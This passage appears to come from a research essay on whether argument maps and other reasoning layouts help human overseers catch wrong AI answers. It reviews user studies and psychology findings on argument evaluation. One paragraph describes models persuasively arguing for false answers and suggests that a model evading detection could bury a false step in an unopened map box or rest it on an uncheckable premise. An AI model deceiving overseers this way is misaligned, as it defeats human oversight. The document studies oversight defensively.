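Wang and colleagues' experiment with Graphionale is the closest to an overseer's situation. People solved puzzles with the help of an AI system's reasoning, shown as either an argument map or text, and in a third of the puzzles the reasoning led to a wrong answer. People who read maps accepted fewer of the wrong answers on word puzzles than people who read text, but they did worse on picture puzzles. For both kinds of puzzle, people gave better ratings to the format that helped them less.

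### How to map a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues first showed ten people at their institution some AI reasoning in prose, followed by a rough map of it. The participants complained that the boxes held so much text that the map saved them no reading, and that they couldn't tell what the lines meant. They also wanted the map to follow the way they solved such questions, by ruling out bad options and comparing the rest. In response, the researchers built Graphionale, in which GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, maps the case for a given answer and labels every line as support or objection. Readers can open or hide branches. The model then turns the same map, with its full sentences, into a text with headings, bullet points and linking words such as "because" and "however".

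Map readers and text readers therefore get the same claims and the same mistakes. The text is also a stronger baseline than the Galway prose was, because its headings show which claims belong to which conclusion.

Most objections on these maps are rival options, shown with the evidence that rules them out. The instructions never ask the model for an objection it can't rebut, so the maps are one-sided by design, even when the answer is right.

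To get maps of wrong answers, Wang and colleagues picked a wrong option at random and gave it to the model as the answer. These maps therefore justify an answer the model was given, and don't show how a model makes a mistake on its own.

One kind of puzzle they used follows objects through a series of swaps. Suppose Alice starts with a red ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a green one. Alice and Bob swap, and then Bob and Claire swap, so Claire ends up with the red ball. A map arguing that she has the blue ball must contain a fault, and two coders found three kinds when they checked 60 maps of wrong answers:

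| Fault | How a map could reach "Claire has the blue ball" | Share of the 60 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | It gives the starting balls and both swaps correctly, then concludes that Bob holds the blue ball after swapping with Alice. | 50% |
| False evidence | It has Alice starting with the blue ball, then follows both swaps correctly. | 43% |
| Missing evidence | It leaves out the swap between Alice and Bob, so Bob still has the blue ball when he swaps with Claire. | 17% |

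The shares add up to more than 100% because some maps had more than one fault. Wrong inferences were most common in word puzzles, and false evidence was most common in picture puzzles. The coders also checked 120 maps of right answers and found almost none of these faults, although 13% of these maps had unnecessary boxes and 8% contained claims about fine visual details that nobody could confirm from the picture.

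### Fifteen puzzles, five wrong answers

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues recruited people online in the United States, and 204 of them passed the attention checks. Each person saw either maps or texts, and either word puzzles or picture puzzles, making four groups of 46 to 57 people.

The word puzzles came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks for testing AI models. In the easy ones, people had to work out when somebody could have visited a place, given a timetable of their day. In the hard ones, they had to put seven things in order from a list of clues, or follow seven objects through a series of swaps. Following the swaps requires updating who holds what at every step, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). In the picture puzzles, people had to work out the rules behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel.

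Each participant did 15 puzzles, five easy and ten hard. They answered each one on their own, then read the AI system's reasoning and could change their answer. For one easy puzzle and four hard ones, the reasoning supported a wrong answer. Participants could nearly double their pay by answering accurately, so they had some reason to check the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues scored them on four measures. For example, a person might end up agreeing with the AI system on eight of the ten puzzles it got right and two of the five it got wrong. On the other three it got wrong, she might find the right answer twice and choose a different wrong answer once.

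| Measure | What it counts | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Wrong AI answers that the person ends up giving | 2/5 = 40% |
| Error correction | Wrong AI answers that the person replaces with the right one | 2/5 = 40% |
| Under-trust | Right AI answers that the person rejects | 2/10 = 20% |
| Appropriate trust | Right AI answers accepted plus wrong ones rejected, out of all answers | (8 + 3)/15 = 73% |

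A person's appropriate trust score can hide a failure to catch errors. Someone who accepted every answer would score 67%, not far below the careful person in the example, because the AI system was right two times out of three.

The measures use only people's final answers. Participants who solved a puzzle on their own and kept their answer after seeing a faulty map count as having corrected an error, while those who had already made the map's mistake before seeing it count as over-trusting. The scores therefore mix skill at puzzles with judgment about AI reasoning. That shouldn't bias the comparison between maps and texts, since participants were randomly assigned to one or the other, but it makes the scores hard to interpret as rates of error detection. Participants also didn't have to point to the faulty step, so the experiment didn't measure whether they could locate it.

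### Word puzzles

On word puzzles, map readers over-trusted the AI less often than text readers, by 14 percentage points (p = 0.033), and corrected its errors more often, by 13 points (p = 0.040). Because the two figures are so close, most of the people who avoided the wrong answer must have found the right one rather than guessing something else. With five wrong AI answers per person, the gain is roughly 0.7 of a question each.

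The gain was mainly on hard puzzles, where over-trust fell by 20 points and error correction rose by 18 (p = 0.002 for both). Wang and colleagues conclude that a map helps only when the reasoning is demanding enough. That's plausible, but each participant saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong answer, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit on easy puzzles. Their test of whether the difference between formats depends on difficulty was also not quite significant for appropriate trust (p = 0.068).

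Larkin and Simon's analysis would predict this kind of advantage, because a reader can check a chain of swaps by going from box to box, without searching a text for the previous step. Participants' comments fit this too. Among map readers with word puzzles, 23% tied their confidence in the display to whether the AI system's reasoning was accurate, compared with 6% of map readers with picture puzzles. One of them wrote that after finding a mistake, they no longer trusted the AI system to give a correct answer.

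A reader who stops trusting the AI system after one mistake will also reject some right answers. Wang and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that, compared with text readers, map readers rejected about 3 points more of the right answers and had appropriate trust only about 3 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. So the map helped people deal with wrong answers but didn't much improve their decisions overall.

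The benefit also depended on the reader. Before the puzzles, participants answered four questions about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Wang and colleagues split the word-puzzle participants at the middle score. In the half who enjoyed thinking more, over-trust was 20 points lower with maps. The other half did about equally well with either format.

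In the whole sample, however, need for cognition made no significant difference to the map's effect on appropriate trust. For each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, the map's effect on over-trust improved by about 14 points and its effect on under-trust worsened by about 7. These changes cancel out because there were twice as many right answers as wrong ones. People who like thinking seem to have become more sceptical of AI reasoning when they saw it as a map, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

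### Picture puzzles

On picture puzzles, map readers' rate of correcting errors was 23 points lower than text readers', their rate of rejecting right answers was 19 points higher, and their appropriate trust was 17 points lower (p < 0.001 for all three). Map readers did worse on both easy and hard puzzles.

The maps helped little here. One example box in the system's instructions is about the sizes of the left-hand shapes, which cycle through medium, small and large. To check that, a reader has to find the shapes in the picture and compare them, and nothing in the picture marks where to look. Participants asked for colours and highlighting on the picture itself, and so did about a quarter of the people who read texts.

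Wang and colleagues suggest that the map gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking, and so made faulty reasoning seem more credible. In support, they note that map readers spent less time on each puzzle, 28 seconds against 37. But if the map had made the reasoning seem more credible, people should have accepted more of the AI system's answers, right and wrong, and they accepted many fewer of the right ones. The coefficients imply that over-trust also rose, by about 11 points, but that difference wasn't significant. Perhaps people got less out of the map, gave up on it sooner and kept their initial answer. That would explain the shorter times and the rejected right answers, but not why they rated the map as more helpful.

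The trouble with picture puzzles may not be specific to maps. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people similar puzzles with AI answers that were right six times out of ten. The wrong answers were mistakes the models had actually made. People who saw a written explanation with the answer did no better than those who saw the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, the group with explanations found the right answer only 16% of the time, the lowest rate of the four groups with AI help, although the differences between those groups could be due to chance.

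On verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, people who saw a written explanation corrected 47.5% of the wrong AI answers, against 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. The explanations for these questions and for the questions about pictures came from different AI models, so the contrast isn't purely between words and pictures. Still, it suggests that some reasoning about pictures is hard to check in any verbal form, including an argument map.

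### Liking the wrong format

Participants rated their experience on seven-point scales. For word puzzles, where the map worked better, map readers were less satisfied than text readers (by 0.76 points), found the display less usable (0.72), thought they had learned less (0.82) and found it more demanding (0.53). For picture puzzles, where the map worked worse, map readers were more satisfied (by 0.74), more engaged (0.99) and rated the reasoning more helpful (0.68), although they found it more demanding (0.94).

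A designer who chose between the formats by asking users would therefore have chosen wrongly both times. But each participant saw only one format, so the preference Wang and colleagues describe is a difference in ratings between two groups. Some of the map readers with word puzzles may also have rated the AI system lower because of its mistakes. If so, their low ratings are partly a sign that the map helped them notice those mistakes.

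People's ratings have not matched their performance in other studies either. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) reports that people understood text explanations better than graphs but found the two about equally usable. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved picture puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI system's answer. Seeing its explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy was 49%.

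Students' ratings of a format can also match how well they perform with it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked AI solutions to school maths problems, and most of the solutions contained a planted mistake. One group read plain text, and another read a diagram with quantities in boxes and arithmetic operations on the lines. The students with diagrams judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly and located the faulty step 85% of the time, compared with 73.5% and 66% for those with plain text. They also gave the diagram the highest ratings for helping them understand and for overall satisfaction.

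This is weaker support for diagrams than it looks, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The localization scores are better evidence, since assuming a solution is wrong doesn't show which step contains the error. Even so, the diagram had features that the plain text lacked, such as colour-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the steps. Two other formats with similar features, one in words and one in pseudo-code, did almost as well.

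### From puzzles to oversight

The word-puzzle result is encouraging for overseers, but most of the differences between the puzzles and an overseer's work make errors easier to catch in the puzzles.

Participants had all the information they needed, because a word puzzle has one right answer, which follows from its text. A patient reader can therefore find a fault in any map of a wrong answer by comparing the boxes with the puzzle. The council could not check the resident's map of the bridge dispute this way. Someone had to look beyond the map to discover that the haulier had objected or that the noise came from motorbikes.

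Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who mostly couldn't check the answer. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, some also saw an explanation arguing that it was right, and some saw arguments for and against it.

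| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. Only the arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. With just 25 people in each group, the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. There is other evidence against one-sided explanations, though. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong AI predictions at least as much as on accurate ones.

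Graphionale's maps and texts are both one-sided explanations in this sense, and the experiment had no group that saw only the AI system's answer. So the result for word puzzles could mean that the map helped people, or that the text misled them and the map misled them less. Either way, the result can help an overseer choose between a map and a text, but it doesn't show that people do better with a map than with the answer alone.

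Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, watched 14 practitioners use an AI system that turned their questions into database queries and drew each query as a diagram. Even specialists tended to over-trust the system when it was wrong, especially when the diagram matched how they would have searched themselves. Some invented circumstances that would make an obviously wrong result true. All the participants had the diagrams, so the study can't show how much the diagrams contributed to the over-trust.

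The faulty maps in Graphionale also weren't designed to mislead. The model was given a wrong answer picked at random from the options, and it wasn't told that the answer was wrong or asked to be convincing. Models now make few mistakes of their own on such puzzles. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 leading models were already scoring above 90% on the collection that the word puzzles came from. When a capable model does get something wrong, the question is likely to be harder and the wrong answer more tempting than a random one.

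A model can also try to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for true or false answers to science questions, and they were no less persuasive when arguing for false ones. After four errors in a row, with the correct answers revealed, people still went along with the misleading assistant 61% of the time. Those who noticed it was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been told to mislead them. Nobody has run the equivalent test with argument maps. A model trying to avoid detection could put its false step in a box that readers are unlikely to open, or choose a premise they can't check.

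The AI system in the experiment was wrong in a third of the puzzles, which is probably more often than most overseers would encounter. If a map lowers over-trust by 14.4 points and raises under-trust by 2.6, as the coefficients for word puzzles imply, it improves decisions overall only when more than about 15% of the AI answers are wrong (2.6 / (14.4 + 2.6) ≈ 0.15). Below that rate, the map would cause more rejections of right answers than it would prevent acceptances of wrong ones. The threshold could be far lower, because the rise in under-trust may not be real and overseers usually mind a missed error much more than a needless rejection.

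The word-puzzle results also warrant some caution on statistical grounds. Wang and colleagues compared maps and texts on four measures, for two kinds of puzzle, overall and by difficulty, and they report no correction for multiple comparisons. Correcting for the four measures alone would require p < 0.0125. The overall results on word puzzles (p = 0.033 and 0.040) would fail that test, while the results on hard word puzzles (p = 0.002) would pass. Their analysis also accounts for differences between participants but not between puzzles. The word-puzzle result therefore depends on five faulty maps, and another five might have given a larger or smaller difference. The statistical evidence for harm on picture puzzles is much stronger.

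All participants in the experiment read finished maps after a short tutorial and none built one, so the results bear on how an overseer should read AI reasoning but leave open whether building a map would have caught more errors. Wang and colleagues would next like to let readers edit the maps. They did not test participants without the maps afterwards, and the "learning" in their survey was the participants' own estimate. All participants had also worked out an answer before seeing the AI system's, which may have made them better critics than an overseer who starts with the map. The study compared the map with only one layout of text, so a differently structured text might have done as well.

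## Six ways of laying out AI reasoning, with planted errors

Graphionale's maps beat text with headings and bullet points on word puzzles, but reasoning in words can be organised in many other ways. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six layouts in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* None of them is an argument map, but the experiment measured localization and false alarms, which Wang and colleagues didn't. A plain step-by-step chain did best on both, although most of its lead could be due to chance.

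### The layouts and the errors

OpenAI's GPT-5 answered each question six times, with different instructions for each layout. Suppose the question is how many hours a haulier loses in a five-day week if a detour adds 40 minutes to each of three trips a day.

| Layout | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 10 hours. |
| Plain chain | Three trips at 40 minutes each add 120 minutes, or 2 hours, a day. Over five days that is 10 hours. |
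| Several chains | Chains that the model produced separately, with a note of how many agreed on 10 hours. |
| Plan first | Plan: find the delay per day, then multiply by the number of days. Then the working. |
| Subproblems | How long is the delay each day? 2 hours. How long is it over five days? 10 hours. |
| Template | A general method for questions of this type, then the same method with these numbers. |

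The real questions came from three public AI benchmarks covering school arithmetic, logic and language puzzles, and factual questions that require combining several passages. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 questions that GPT-5 got right in all six layouts. This prevented the layouts from differing in accuracy, but it probably also removed the harder questions. The remaining rationales averaged fewer than four steps.

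The researchers then planted a single error in some of the rationales, either a wrong calculation, such as "three trips at 40 minutes add 140 minutes", or a false premise, such as "the haulier works six days a week".

### How the scoring worked

Fifty students at Oregon State University took part. Each student checked one problem for errors in all six layouts, shown in random order. Some versions contained an error and others were correct. For each version, the student could name the step with the error, choose "No error" or choose "I cannot determine".

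An answer of "I cannot determine" counted as reporting an error, so it was a detection on a faulty rationale and a false alarm on a correct one, even though the student may only have been unsure. The localization score covered only students who named a step in a faulty rationale, which left out anyone who missed the error or couldn't place it. The plain chain's 95.5% is 21 of 22 students, but 24 students saw a faulty plain chain. The table gives localization both as a share of the students who named a step and as a share of all who saw a faulty rationale.

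| Layout | Detection | Localization, if a step was named | Localization, all faulty versions | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 25/26 (96%) | 15/25 (60%) | 58% | 3/24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain chain | 22/24 (92%) | 21/22 (95.5%) | 87.5% | 2/26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several chains | 43/46 (93%) | 30/41 (73%) | 65% | 13/104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan first | 23/24 (96%) | 12/21 (57.1%) | 50% | 5/26 (19.2%) | 13 |
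| Subproblems | 24/26 (92%) | 19/21 (90.5%) | 73% | 5/24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26/27 (96%) | 12/23 (52%) | 44% | 4/23 (17%) | 7 |

The counts for several chains are larger because students judged three chains each. Five students saw no difference in helpfulness between the layouts. Even the "bare" answers evidently included some working, since 25 students named a faulty step in one, though ten of them named the wrong step.

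### Which differences could be chance

Nearly everyone noticed the errors in every layout, perhaps because a student who has read other versions of the same solution can spot the odd one out without following its reasoning. An overseer usually sees only one version. Because detection was so high throughout, the experiment can't show which layout best helps people notice that something is wrong.

The gaps in false alarms amount to only a few students, though they look large as percentages. If three fewer students had reported an error in a correct plan-first rationale, that layout would have matched the plain chain. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.42 for the plain chain against plan-first and p = 0.24 against subproblems. Pooling the plan-first, subproblem and template layouts gives 14 false alarms in 73, and the difference from the plain chain could still easily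 be chance (p ≈ 0.2). Reliably distinguishing a rate of 8% from one of 20% would take about 120 correct rationales per layout, and this experiment had about 25.

The localization result is stronger. When students named a step, they were right 21 times out of 22 with the plain chain and 12 out of 21 with plan-first, a gap chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Chance would just as rarely produce the gap between the plain chain and the template, but it could easily produce the one between the plain chain and subproblems (p ≈ 0.6).

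However, the test treats each student's answer as independent evidence, and there were only six faulty plan-first rationales, with about four readers each. If the error was hard to place in two or three of them, that alone could explain most of the nine wrong answers. For example, a plan might include the mistaken step "multiply by six days", which the working then carries out. A student who pointed to the working would have understood the mistake but lost the mark.

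Students who found the step with the error also didn't always identify the type of error. Of the 21 who found the step in a plain chain, ten identified the type. None of the 12 who found it in a plan-first rationale did, which is odd enough to suggest a problem with the planted errors or the answer options.

Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions only in the subproblem and template layouts, where they could alter a fact cleanly. So every faulty plain chain concerned arithmetic or a puzzle, while some of the faulty subproblem and template rationales were factual. The template's low localization score may therefore partly reflect harder questions. The comparison between the plain chain and plan-first layouts doesn't have this problem, because the errors in both came from the same six questions.

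### Whether students preferred the wrong layout

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer layouts that help them less. Plan-first did get the most votes for overall helpfulness, but only 13 to the plain chain's 11. When asked which layout made it easiest to detect incorrect steps, 16 students chose the plain chain and six chose plan-first. The plain chain also got the highest average rating for ease of understanding, 4.12 out of 5 against 3.62 for plan-first.

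Subproblems got the most votes for showing where the reasoning went wrong (13, against 10 for the plain chain) and for helping students evaluate the solution critically (16). Students did locate errors well with subproblems, so the first preference was reasonable. The argument that they were wrong to prefer subproblems depends on the false alarms, which may be due to chance.

Students also rated how much they would rely on the reasoning, but on a different problem from the one with the errors. Those ratings therefore can't show whether a layout made anyone trust a faulty rationale.

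### Seeing the structure

Layouts with explicit structure did little to help students see that structure. When asked where the reasoning changed approach, 58% of students picked out a step with the plain chain, 60% with plan-first and 64% with the template. Students also disagreed about which step mattered most to the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.30 with the plain chain, 0.19 with subproblems and 0.11 with the template.

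Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which earlier steps in a model's reasoning text influenced later ones, then asked people to identify them. People were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. People can still judge whether one step is a good reason for the next, so the lines in a map drawn from such a text can show what supports what. But an overseer who takes those lines as a record of how the model reached its answer will often be wrong.

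### Changing the display but not the words

Each layout in Lim and colleagues' experiment had its own instructions, so the texts also differed in wording, length and detail. An experiment in *HoT* (2025) avoids this problem by giving two groups the same text, with highlights for only one group. The model adds these highlights to mark the key facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them. Sixty-three students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with two minutes for each answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

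Students with highlights were about 15 seconds faster per answer but recognised only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% for students without highlights. They did slightly better on right answers (84% against 79%). Judging by the published standard deviations, the loss on wrong answers is probably real, but the gain on right ones could be chance. If both differences are taken at face value, highlights improve judgments overall only when fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. That may suit an ordinary user of a reliable system, but highlights are a poor choice for an overseer whose job is to catch the wrong answers.

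Zhou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their students caught more errors with colour-coded quantities than with plain text. But almost all the solutions in that experiment were wrong, so students had good reason to keep looking, and they had no time limit. Colour may help people who are already looking for a mistake but reassure those who are still deciding whether to look.

The timing of the display seems to matter less. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people an AI system's reasoning either at once, after a short delay or when they clicked a button. People accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers respectively, and the differences were not significant. A closing sentence about confidence had more effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a remark like "I am confident in my reasoning", and 84% when it ended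 with doubt. The soundness of the reasoning had a smaller effect, with 94% of answers accepted when it was sound and 86% when it was flawed. In the paper's example, however, the answer is right even when the reasoning is flawed, so accepting it was not a mistake.

Showing more of the reasoning didn't help people reject wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment with entrance-exam problems either. People who read the model's full reasoning accepted 54% of the wrong answers and those who read a summary accepted 51%, effectively the same as the 54% for people who saw only the answer. People judged the answer correctly 56% of the time when they found the full reasoning helpful and 67% of the time when they didn't. Reasoning that reads well seems to make people less wary. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) noticed much the same in *Plausibility as Failure*, where people grading AI answers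 accepted well-formed wrong answers more often as the tasks became denser.

### Errors that leave nothing to point at

Lim and colleagues planted only errors that a reader could point to, either a wrong sum or a false statement. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) also planted omissions by removing a premise or step that the conclusion needed. Each of their 800 participants read one AI judgment, with its reasoning, on whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

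| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Omission | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

These rates may be so much lower than the 92% to 96% in Lim and colleagues' experiment because each person saw only one rationale, with nothing to compare it to. Moral judgments are also harder to check than sums. Even the low rate for omissions is inflated, because some people report errors when there aren't any. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning that six AI models produced on their own.

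Confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that someone reported an error by about 40%, but hardly changed how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. The drop is averaged over sound and flawed reasoning, so part of it could be fewer false alarms.

The result on omissions is the worrying one for argument maps. The Rabbit Rule could help a reader notice a missing co-premise on a map, but none of the displays in these experiments prompted readers to make such a check.

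### Why maps might still help on hard puzzles

Lim and colleagues' results don't contradict the finding that maps reduced over-trust on hard word puzzles, because neither experiment compared a map with a plain chain. Graphionale's text had headings, which made it more like the subproblem layout than a plain chain. A plain chain might have done as well as the map. Headings and plans may also give people more to read without showing which step depends on which, while the lines on a map do show this.

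The tasks differed too. Someone checking a four-step solution can hold all of it in mind, so a diagram saves them little searching. Tracking seven objects through a series of swaps is much more demanding. *ReTrace* (2025) suggests that structure helps when reasoning is long. Its participants wrote better summaries of a model's strategy with a structured visual display than with the raw text, which one of them compared to "a book without chapters". They also estimated how much of the reasoning the model had spent checking its work far more accurately, with a median error of 0.3 percentage points on either of two displays, compared with 14.6 on the raw text. But they were trying to understand the reasoning, which is different from finding a mistake in it.

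The errors also required different kinds of checking. When an error is planted in an otherwise correct solution, the reader has to test individual steps, and extra text means more to test. In Graphionale, the whole rationale supported a wrong answer, and people had already tried the puzzle themselves. Someone who had the right answer could follow the map down from its conclusion until it differed from their own solution.

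## Judging one's own argument as if it were someone else's

People judge an argument more strictly when they think someone else made it, which is the main reason to expect that an overseer might do better if another person builds the map. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave people their own arguments back as if someone else had written them. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected what they had written a few minutes earlier. The arguments were written explanations of answers to logic problems, not maps, so the results apply to maps only by analogy.

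### The swap

In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five logic problems online, each with an unstated premise. In such a problem, a yard might hold vans, among other vehicles, with none of the vans electric, and the question would be what follows about the vehicles in the yard. The unstated premise is that vans are vehicles, so it follows only that some of the vehicles aren't electric, though it is tempting to answer that none of them is. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice.

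The participants then saw the problems again. Each problem came with a reminder of their own answer, along with a different answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and they could change their minds. On four problems the reminder was accurate. On the fifth, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as the other person's. Participants who had chosen a wrong answer were told they had chosen the right one, and those who had answered correctly were told they had chosen the most common wrong answer.

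At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked who had noticed it. They analysed only the people who hadn't.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Did not notice the swap | 47% | 54% |
| Of those, rejected their own argument | 60/108 (56%) | 50/86 (58%) |
| ... when their answer was wrong | 42/64 (66%) | 34/49 (69%) |
| ... when their answer was right | 18/44 (41%) | 16/37 (43%) |

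The second experiment also measured how critical people were while writing their arguments. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they wrote. On the problem the researchers later swapped, the people who missed the swap abandoned 20% of their wrong answers at this stage and 24% of their right ones, so writing an argument did not weed out errors. When they read the same arguments under another person's name, they rejected far more of the bad ones than of the good ones.

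But they also rejected more than 40% of the sound arguments. If those rejections count as false alarms, these readers were strict but only moderately accurate.

### What else could explain the rejections

Roughly half of the participants noticed the swap, and they were often the better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed it, against 41% of those who had answered wrongly. Discover's article on the study, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, therefore suggests that the rest may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The researchers excluded people who said they had noticed, though some of them probably hadn't, because only a third could identify the swapped problem. Even so, a careful overseer may resemble the people the researchers excluded.

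The swap also made the problem easier. Participants had originally chosen among five answers, but now they saw only two, one right and one wrong, so guessing between them would have been right half the time. People who missed the swap ended up with the right answer 62% of the time in the first experiment and 64% in the second, up from 41% and 43%. Some of that improvement may come from the shorter list. A group that saw both answers without any argument would have shown how much the shorter list contributed.

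People may also have stuck with an answer simply because they thought it was their own. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments. People estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw another person's estimates without any arguments. In the first experiment, they moved their estimate only 23% of the way towards the other person's on ordinary questions. On the swapped question, the number shown as the other person's was their own original estimate, and the number shown as theirs was one they had never given or had given for a different country. They still moved only 39% of the way back to their original estimate. In the other three experiments, they moved between 22% and 29% of the way back. They preferred the substituted number because they thought it was their own answer.

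This loyalty probably explains some of the rejections in the 2016 experiments, especially of good arguments. It can't explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, because the label was equally misleading for both. That difference, 66% versus 41%, is therefore better evidence of critical reading than the headline figure of 56%. The second experiment replicated the difference, but no other team seems to have done so.

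### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

The experiments tested a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade each other and assess each other's attempts at persuasion. A speaker who wants to persuade someone has little use for arguments against her own position, so she mostly finds arguments for it, a tendency called confirmation bias or myside bias. A listener can gain from a good argument and be harmed by a misleading one, so he should be able to tell them apart.

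The theory also predicts that speakers will be lazy. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, imagines a couple choosing a flat. Martin prefers Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter, and Sarah objects that hers would be longer. He answers that she travels to work only twice a week. He could have prepared that reply in advance, along with replies to a dozen objections she never makes, but waiting for her objection was less work.

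Reasoning should then work best when people who disagree talk to each other, and on some problems it does. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule, only about 10% of people find the right answer alone. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, groups reached 80%. Transcripts show that most people changed their minds only after someone thoroughly convinced them.

Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, considers their theory an important advance but argues that it covers only part of what psychologists study as reasoning. *The enduring enigma of reason* disputes the claim that myside bias is an evolutionary adaptation. An overseer can ignore both disputes, because she only needs to know whether judging others' arguments more strictly helps people find mistakes, not why they do it.

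### Strict readers and accurate readers

The more serious objection is that disagreement makes people reject more arguments without making them better at telling good from bad. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, illustrate this with two imaginary readers. One accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, while the other accepts 60% and 20%. The stricter reader catches more bad arguments, but by a standard statistical measure both are equally good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

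Students judged one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. One unsound argument was that television violence causes real violence because children who watch it often comment on the shows. When students disbelieved the claim, they rejected more arguments, both sound and unsound, but were no better at distinguishing the sound ones from the unsound ones.

The participants in the swap experiments did tell good arguments from bad ones, perhaps because the problems had provable answers and people cared little about what those answers were. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, reports three experiments in which people rated arguments on political subjects they cared about more, such as abortion. People rated good arguments above bad ones, but whether they agreed with the conclusion mattered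 more, about three times as much in the first experiment according to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. One test used arguments that contradicted themselves. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions, and each side preferred its own version.

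Results like these are a problem for the theory. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, accept that evidence of a deep bias against challenging reasons would count against their hypotheses. Mercier argues that people assess a challenging argument fairly, but then think of counterarguments that nobody is there to answer. This could explain why people refuse to change their minds, but it is a less convincing explanation of why they rate the argument itself as weak, unless the counterarguments affect the rating too. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found something like that. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result.

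Strictness can also cause an overseer to make more wrong decisions than it prevents. Suppose she rejects 66% of bad arguments and 41% of good ones, as in the first swap experiment. She'll make more correct decisions than someone who accepts everything only if more than about 38% of the arguments are bad. Now suppose the AI system is right 85% of the time, she would be right 60% of the time on her own, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, only the AI system would be right in 34, and only she would be right in 9. So when exactly one of them is right, the AI system is wrong only about 21% of the time. In those cases, her strictness would lead to more wrong decisions than accepting everything, though she would miss fewer errors.

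### Whether an AI system counts as an opponent

In the swap experiments, the argument seemed to come from another person and to support an answer the reader thought she had rejected. The design can't separate the effects of these two factors, but Trouche and colleagues think disagreement is what matters. They cite earlier work in which people who agreed with a conclusion examined the argument for it only superficially, regardless of who had made it. An overseer who has no opinion about the bridge and asks an AI system for one has no view of her own that could conflict with the system's answer.

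Mercier and Sperber predict that the source of an argument affects how much effort people put into understanding it, but that for a given amount of effort, people reach the same verdict whoever made the argument. For example, a competent audience finds a mathematical proof equally convincing whether it comes from a scoundrel or a scrupulously honest person. In a preliminary experiment they report, people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether the sources were highly trusted or highly distrusted.

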